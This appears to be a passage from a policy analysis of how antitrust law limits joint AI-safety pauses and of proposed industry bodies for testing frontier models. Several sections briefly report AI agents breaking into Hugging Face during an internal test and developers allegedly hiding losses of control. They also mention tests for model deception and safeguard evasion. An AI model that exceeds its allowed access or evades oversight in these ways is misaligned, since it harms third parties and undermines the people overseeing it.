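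The geneticists who signed the 1974 letter also wanted a government agency to take over, but they stopped their own experiments first. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did not promise to stop anything because, they acknowledged, no company could realistically slow down alone while its competitors carried on. A joint pause by several companies might avoid that problem, although it could conflict with competition law.

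The statement seems to weaken the claim that institutions below national government must act when governments do not, because the people with the most direct control over frontier AI considered what to do about its risks and asked a national government for help. They seem to have thought that staff and companies could not manage the problem on their own. Supporters of the claim can reply that the statement was itself an act by people outside government and may have made national action more likely. Both readings can be true if the most useful thing staff can do is press governments to act.

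It is difficult to attribute any result to the statement alone. Keith reported in December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, though the signatories had asked for something narrower and more international. Company chiefs have since made their own proposals, so nobody could confidently credit their staff with any agreement that followed. Without waiting for the government, the signatories could also announce in advance what would make them stop work, such as evidence that their employer had hidden another loss of control. If more than a thousand people made that promise, their employers would have a reason to avoid such an event, which a request to the government does not give them.

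## The US engineers' society and the legal limits on collective restraint

A thousand engineers who promised to stop work together, or four companies that agreed to pause, would first have to consider American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A company that loses a private suit owes three times the damage it caused. In 1978, in a case about engineers, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a danger to the public could excuse an agreement that restrained competition.

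### Why the engineers lost

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which decades later helped develop the licensing examination for software engineers, had about 69,000 members and a code of ethics that forbade them to compete on price. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing the fee, and an engineer had to withdraw if a client insisted on comparing prices.

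The Justice Department sued in 1972. As NSPE recounts, the society conceded that the rule limited competition but argued that competition between engineers endangered the public, because an engineer who won a job with a very low bid might skimp on design and inspection, and the building might fall down. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge thought this defence irrelevant and made no findings on whether low bids were dangerous.

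In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), no justice voted to uphold the ban. Justice John Paul Stevens called the safety defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", in the opinion reproduced by Justia. Congress, he reasoned, had assumed that competition gives buyers better and safer work as well as lower prices, because buyers can weigh one offer against another. A court may ask whether a particular agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but it may not ask whether competition is a bad idea in some line of work. People who think so have to persuade Congress. (Engineers had already done this for federal contracts. In 1972 Congress told agencies to choose architects and engineers on their qualifications before negotiating a price.)

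Stevens's assumption works better for the client who pays for a bridge than for the drivers who cross it, because the drivers do not compare offers. The Court knew that engineers' mistakes could kill third parties, but it still refused to make an exception for projects that affect public safety. That makes it less likely that a court would treat AI developers differently because their technology endangers people who never bought it.

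The Court did leave professions some room. Stevens accepted that ethical rules can regulate and promote competition, and that courts would judge such rules under the rule of reason. A rule against deceptively low bids might qualify, and he said the society could ask the trial court to allow one. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained to fellow engineers that the ruling only stopped the society from forbidding its members to submit bids. An individual engineer could still refuse to bid, because the offence was the agreement among engineers.

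The trial court's remedy barred the society from publishing any opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that this violated free speech, though Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on that point, according to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia. An association that enforces an unlawful ban on a practice may therefore also lose the right to call that practice unethical.

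### Standards, boycotts and licensing boards

A professional body can also break the law without meaning to. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's boiler code, which states had written into law. A small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about such devices. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, which cast doubt on the devices' safety, and the manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to Hydrolevel's customers.

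The Court held the society liable, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, which was why customers believed them. The Court thought a society facing damages would take more care over who spoke in its name.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved a more sympathetic group, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people at public expense for fees that nearly everyone thought too low. In 1983 they refused new cases until the city paid more, and it gave in within about two weeks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, took action against them. The Court held that the boycott was illegal *per se*, even if higher fees would have given defendants better lawyers.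 The Constitution had protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to win equal rights, but it did not protect the lawyers, because they were demanding more money for themselves.

In a related case in 1943, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the American Medical Association and its Washington branch for conspiring against Group Health, a non-profit organisation that employed salaried doctors to treat its members for a prepaid fee (opinion on Justia). The Court rejected the associations' claim that their campaign was a labour dispute, which the law would have exempted.

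A state licensing board can also face antitrust suits, even though it exercises public power. In North Carolina, six of the dental board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they often sold for less than dentists did. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board could be sued like any private group of competitors.

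States may replace competition with regulation if they wish, and the Sherman Act does not stop a legislature from doing so. When a state leaves the regulating to private parties, or to a board that people active in the trade control, they are protected only if they pass a two-part test:

1. The state has clearly stated a policy of displacing competition in that field.
2. State officials actively supervise what the private parties or the board do. The officials must review the substance of decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the trade themselves.

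The dentists failed the second part of the test because no official had reviewed their letters. A city must pass only the first part, since the Court considers a city less likely than a private group to pursue its own profit. Cambridge's ordinance on genetic research would therefore have needed authority from the state but not state supervision.

### Europe allows more justifications

European courts will consider the kind of argument that Stevens refused to hear. The Dutch bar association forbade its members to form partnerships with accountants, and two lawyers who wanted to join accountancy firms challenged the rule. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Union's Court of Justice agreed that the rule restricted competition but upheld it. The court found that the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary to keep lawyers independent and their clients' secrets safe, and that it went no further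 than necessary for that purpose.

A European association of AI engineers could use *Wouters* to defend a rule about dangerous work. It would have to show that the rule was no stricter than the danger justified, which is hard when experts disagree about the danger. The ruling would be less useful to rival developers who jointly decided to hold back products. The Court of Justice has since said, in judgments including one in 2023 on football's proposed Super League, that this defence does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a joint decision of this kind could easily count as one. The developers would then have to prove, under a separate exemption in the EU treaty, that consumers gained more than they lost.

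European regulators also have a reason to watch agreements that rivals make in the name of safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about a billion dollars because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers discussing safeguards could be tempted to make a similar agreement.

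### Three kinds of refusal

Suppose ACM threatened to expel anyone who worked on AI that can improve itself. An American court would probably reject the risk of extinction as a defence. The ban might still be lawful, because under the rule of reason the plaintiff must first show real harm to competition, and members could leave ACM and keep their jobs. But the case against ACM would grow stronger as more engineers obeyed. A court might also treat the ban as an organised boycott of the developers, like the doctors' campaign against Group Health. ACM would face much less legal risk if it published an opinion that the work was unethical and left each member to decide. It could enforce a ban with confidence only if a state adopted the rule as its own policy and supervised how ACM applied it.

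**Staff jointly refuse to do it.** Employees are in the strongest legal position. The Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that human labour "is not a commodity", and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 together exempt workers from antitrust law when they act jointly in a labour dispute. It is less clear whether a refusal on moral grounds counts as a labour dispute. In the nearest precedent, from 1982, the Supreme Court held that the 1932 law barred an injunction against dockworkers who refused to load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. But in another case that year, it held that the same boycott broke a separate labour law, which protects businesses that are not party to a dispute.

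The exemption does not cover the self-employed, so the Washington lawyers could not use it, and contractors who test AI models might not be able to either. Workers also lose it if they combine with businesses to restrain trade. Anthropic's chief executive signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement alongside staff, but that statement asked the government to act, and American courts protect joint appeals to government even when competitors make them. If executives helped organise a refusal to work at several companies, the refusal would look like an agreement between the companies.

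Staff who stop work together could also lose their jobs, even if the Sherman Act allows what they do. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect those who stop work because they fear for humanity.

A standards body can usually withhold approval lawfully if it applies published criteria honestly, gives the developer a hearing and keeps the developer's rivals out of the decision. Under a 2004 law, courts must judge a standards body's work under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the government of its activities is liable only for actual damages if it loses. Keeping rivals off the committee is difficult because most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge one work for a company that builds them. The boiler experts in *Hydrolevel* likewise worked for companies in their industry. If the developers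 also agreed among themselves not to release anything without approval, a plaintiff could sue over that agreement as a limit on output.

### A pause agreed by rival developers

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are limiting output, which courts ordinarily condemn *per se*. If a court applied the rule of reason instead, the developers would still have to overcome the engineers' case.

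He tested this on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Legal position, on Felstead's analysis |
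|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | More defensible, but one company's failed test still restricts its rivals |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | Serious risk of illegality *per se* |

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies promise to notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but each of those promises would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

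Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. Clubic reports that he also thinks the law on ancillary restraints protects agreements to slow down. That law allows a restriction that is a necessary part of wider, legitimate cooperation, so it suits a short pause within a joint testing programme much better than a general promise to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their position worse by talking about speed, when they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and treated later release dates as a consequence. Under current American law, an open-ended agreement to slow down is probably illegal, but companies could at least argue that a brief, narrowly defined pause after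 a failed joint test is legal.

A court may soon have to consider whether AI companies can legally agree to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September 2026 for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging an illegal agreement (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that any one of the companies may slow down for safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They object to the companies doing so together, and cite the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination.

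The plaintiffs must first prove there was an agreement. Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of one, particularly if the companies kept training models as fast as before. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling was procedural and did not settle the main question.

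Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. An article in Just Security describes company lawyers who find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks and did not need a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which cites Bloomberg. Legal uncertainty evidently has not stopped the largest companies from talking, though it is a more plausible obstacle to an actual pause.

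### Should developers get an exemption?

The mildest proposal is for new official guidance. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The comment period closed in May, and by the summer the agencies had issued nothing, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Guidance would reassure company lawyers, but it would not bind the subscribers who are suing or any state attorneys general who might sue.

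The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill from U.S. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would create a statutory exemption. Asianet Newsable, again citing Bloomberg, says the exemption covers information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. On that description, developers could warn each other about a dangerous model but could not agree to stop building similar ones. Bloomberg's source said that legislators had added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

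Amodei wanted somewhat more, asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

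Officials were unreceptive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and suggested ways to structure safety talks without an exemption.

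Other critics say that the law already allows what the companies need. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Officials often cite a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. But as the Mondaq article notes, that statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The critics argue persuasively that companies can already share warnings, but they have said much less about whether companies may agree to pause development.

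In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that regulators who began weighing safety against competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids, would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. Another doubted that developers could be trusted with the task and preferred regulation in advance.

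A president's approval does not make an agreement lawful. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The same rule applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The companies promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

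Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. He also thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term. Amodei (2026) has since set out principles for AI legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

A state might be able to act sooner. If California's legislature declared that frontier developers should pause together after a failed safety test, and state officials reviewed each pause and could end it, the companies could claim the antitrust immunity that North Carolina's dentists lacked. Courts might hesitate to let one state supervise a restriction affecting customers everywhere, and Congress could override the state law. California would also need officials who understood the safety tests well enough to overrule the companies, because merely approving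 the developers' decisions would fail the second part of the legal test for immunity.

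## The proposed industry body for testing frontier models

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new body, funded mostly by the AI industry, to test frontier models before their release. One form he suggested was a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public agency's supervision. That supervision matters in practice, and it also reduces the antitrust risk. American brokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

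### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was advancing AI faster than anyone could understand it. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body first and other countries to build on it. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need sought-after specialists and a lot of computing power.

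The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios in an interview (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent members would hold the majority and would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. His written proposal does not mention an independent majority.

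The review would work like this:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harms. It also looks for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
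4. If a critical weakness appears after release, the developer works with the body to fix it.

Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. At first the body would consult developers when designing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. Hassabis suggested revising the tests every three months to begin with.

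Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply in the voluntary phase by handing over a model a week before release. A larger weakness is that the review happens shortly before release, and a model can do harm earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Hassabis would encourage developers to keep strong internal security and vet key staff, but his mandatory test would apply only to models intended for release. An existential catastrophe could begin with a model that its developer never meant to release. Also, if the thresholds for testing rise with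 the state of the art, a model that needed testing last year may not need it this year, although it is just as able to help someone make a pathogen.

The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* pointed out that exempting start-ups and universities with less capable models helps Hassabis answer the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to hold back smaller competitors. The exemption is only a partial answer, because a start-up would lose it just as it began to compete with the companies funding the body. The independent majority on the board is therefore more important than its absence from the written proposal suggests.

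### A federal agency instead

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei would rather give the job to a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wants the agency to be able to block model releases from the day it opens, whereas under Hassabis's plan a developer could ignore a bad result until the tests became compulsory.

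Hassabis's approach is faster because companies can start sharing models without waiting for Congress. An industry-funded body could also pay higher salaries than a federal agency can. But it could never make its own tests compulsory, because only the government can bar a product from the American market. Both men therefore depend on Washington to act eventually, and neither was offering a substitute for national regulation.

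The government had already shown that it could stop a release. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". The episode weakens the premise that national governments will not act on AI, although an order issued without published rules gives little indication of what they will do next time.

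Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other developers for months before he published. He said the leaders of the other major developers agreed with him in broad terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the plan "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. A week after publication, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building. These expressions of support did not commit anyone to join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected any industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta wants each developer to take responsibility for its own products.

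### The body without its supervisor

Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026. By early December its prospective founders had not announced a launch, and they were planning a version without the federal supervision he had asked for.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body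 by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, relaying more of The Information's reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. A national government thus declined a task and passed it to industry, much as the claim about lower-level institutions supposes, except that the companies had wanted the government involved.

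The new body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should keep promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but several planners doubted that the center had the resources to keep up. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments. They had not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

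A federal supervisor might still return. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* reports that in October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the body Hassabis took as his model.

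### Why brokers obey FINRA

That model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses them, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes.

FINRA's strength comes from a federal law that requires almost every firm dealing in securities with the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only general one, so a firm it expels has to give up that business. It can also bar an individual from working for any member firm. Unlike an engineer expelled by ACM, a broker barred by FINRA has to find another occupation.

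The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, and inspects FINRA's operations. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This supervision makes the arrangement more accountable and may also be what keeps it constitutional, because American courts allow Congress to give a private body a role in regulation only if a public agency has the final say.

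Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, tested that principle. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm expelled after finding that it had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which would normally have delayed the expulsion. In 2023 FINRA accused the firm of continuing the misconduct in breach of an interim order, and used a faster procedure to seek immediate expulsion. Alpine sued, arguing that a private organisation was exercising government power.

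In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., partly agreed. It ruled that FINRA could continue its proceedings but could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC could review the decision. An expelled brokerage might go out of business before the SEC looked at its case, and winning afterward would not save it. The judges were deciding on a temporary injunction, so they said only that Alpine would probably win this point. They did not hold FINRA as a whole unconstitutional, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

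The ruling creates a difficulty for an AI body that might have to act quickly. If a law made the body's approval a condition of release, a developer could argue that a refusal should not take effect until a federal agency had reviewed it. The developer might lose, because delaying a new product is less drastic than closing a firm. But legislators would be wise to give the agency the power to confirm a refusal within days, and staff who could understand the tests. Amodei's federal agency would avoid the problem because it would be part of the government. The authority that the three companies are planning would also avoid it, in a sense, because it would exercise no government power and could only exclude a developer from a voluntary membership.

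FINRA has also missed serious fraud. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its predecessor had received credible warnings from several people about Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Staff did not investigate properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell within their jurisdiction. A body that examines frontier models only before release could similarly fail to investigate warnings about what happens inside a developer's offices because it doubts that it has jurisdiction there.

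### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

No law required companies to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), yet every American company that ran a nuclear power plant did. The companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, hence the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

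INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO employees and experienced staff from other companies, who know from their own jobs where people cut corners. It spends around two weeks watching operators at work, interviewing them and checking equipment. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO keeps the ratings from the public but has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. Rees describes how uncomfortable this was for a chief executive whose peers saw his plant rated near the bottom. Confidentiality probably made plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it left the public unable to check whether INPO was too lenient.

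Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment, because each operator has a stake in how well the others run their reactors. American operators insure their plants' property through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the affected plant's own liability insurance covers.

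Peer pressure still failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, and the owner had done little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left early the next year. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the commission's power to close a plant, even though INPO preferred not to invoke that power.

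Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply over the following two decades. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more when their reactors keep running. Neither body prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

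AI companies are to some extent harmed by each other's failures, since the intruder at Hugging Face damaged trust in more than one developer. But INPO's model would be harder for them to adopt than it was for electricity companies. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by letting a colleague from another state inspect their control room. OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Google's engineers examine how it trains its models, because the two companies compete. Developers also do not share the cost of each other's accidents. Legislators could change that with a compulsory insurance pool. They would need to decide who pays for smaller disasters, but they would not need to agree on how likely extinction is.

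### What happened to Responsible Care

The chemical industry set up a programme with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In its first decade, the American programme did not require outside inspections, and the association expelled no one for breaking the codes.

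Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's effect on pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which larger factories report the chemicals they release. Their sample contained more than 3,000 chemical plants owned by well over a thousand firms, most of which had not joined.

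They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. A firm's score was the average of its plants' results. Finally, they compared how quickly members' and non-members' scores improved from year to year, allowing for other differences between the firms.

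Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that some companies had joined for the reputation and then done little, because nothing happened to those that fell short. Their data could not show whether the programme made members worse, because firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. The data also do not show whether non-members adopted similar practices because the programme had made them normal.

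Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed self-selection in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), with data up to 2001. They used differences in regulatory pressure, which affected whether firms joined, to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joined. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. This is stronger evidence against the programme than the original study, provided that regulatory pressure affected a plant's pollution only through membership.

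*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found better results for accidents than for pollution. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of more than two thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI developers have a similar incentive to prevent failures that embarrass them or drive away customers. They have less incentive to spend money on preventing an unlikely catastrophe that would harm everyone.

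Sanctions may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms in its industry. A forestry programme that threatened to expel companies for breaking its rules attracted cleaner firms. The chemical association has since introduced outside certification, so the studies are not evidence against the programme in its present form. They still suggest that an AI body should decide how to punish members before inviting them to join.

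### What AI developers have done together

The leading developers have a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical guidance and set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and dangerous abilities. In late 2026 the Forum was taking public comments, until 21 December, on a draft framework for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This work is useful, but the Forum does not approve models or fine anyone, and a member could ignore guidance it disliked.

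#### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out three steps: evaluators from outside organisations working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not anyone else followed, and promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments were public promises, with no contract between the companies and no penalty for falling short.

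On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, said its assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them but was not on an approved list.

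OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Access to models is valuable, and outsiders rarely had so much of it before, but it will not reveal everything. If California is right that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public, an assessor would be more likely to learn of such incidents by talking to staff than by testing the finished model. Engineers who must be on a list before they can speak freely to an assessor may also prefer to say nothing. INPO's inspectors have access to plants and can question the operators they watch, whereas OpenAI can still decide who talks to assessors and what the assessors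 may read.

#### The White House accord

Six companies joined President Trump in the White House accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The one-page document describes four layers of control. On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

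| Layer | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Companies announce how they will introduce controls by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
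| An independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports | Companies aim to hold a first compliance review by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also does not specify what an auditor must test or who is qualified to do it. Each company can choose its own auditor, who does not need a public credential of the kind California has begun to offer.

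The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favourable. The institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the promises are public, the FTC might punish a company that breaks them. This is possible, since the FTC can act against businesses that deceive the public. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word, but much easier to prove that it had missed a promised date for hiring an auditor. The December dates therefore make the accord a little more enforceable than it was when the companies signed it.

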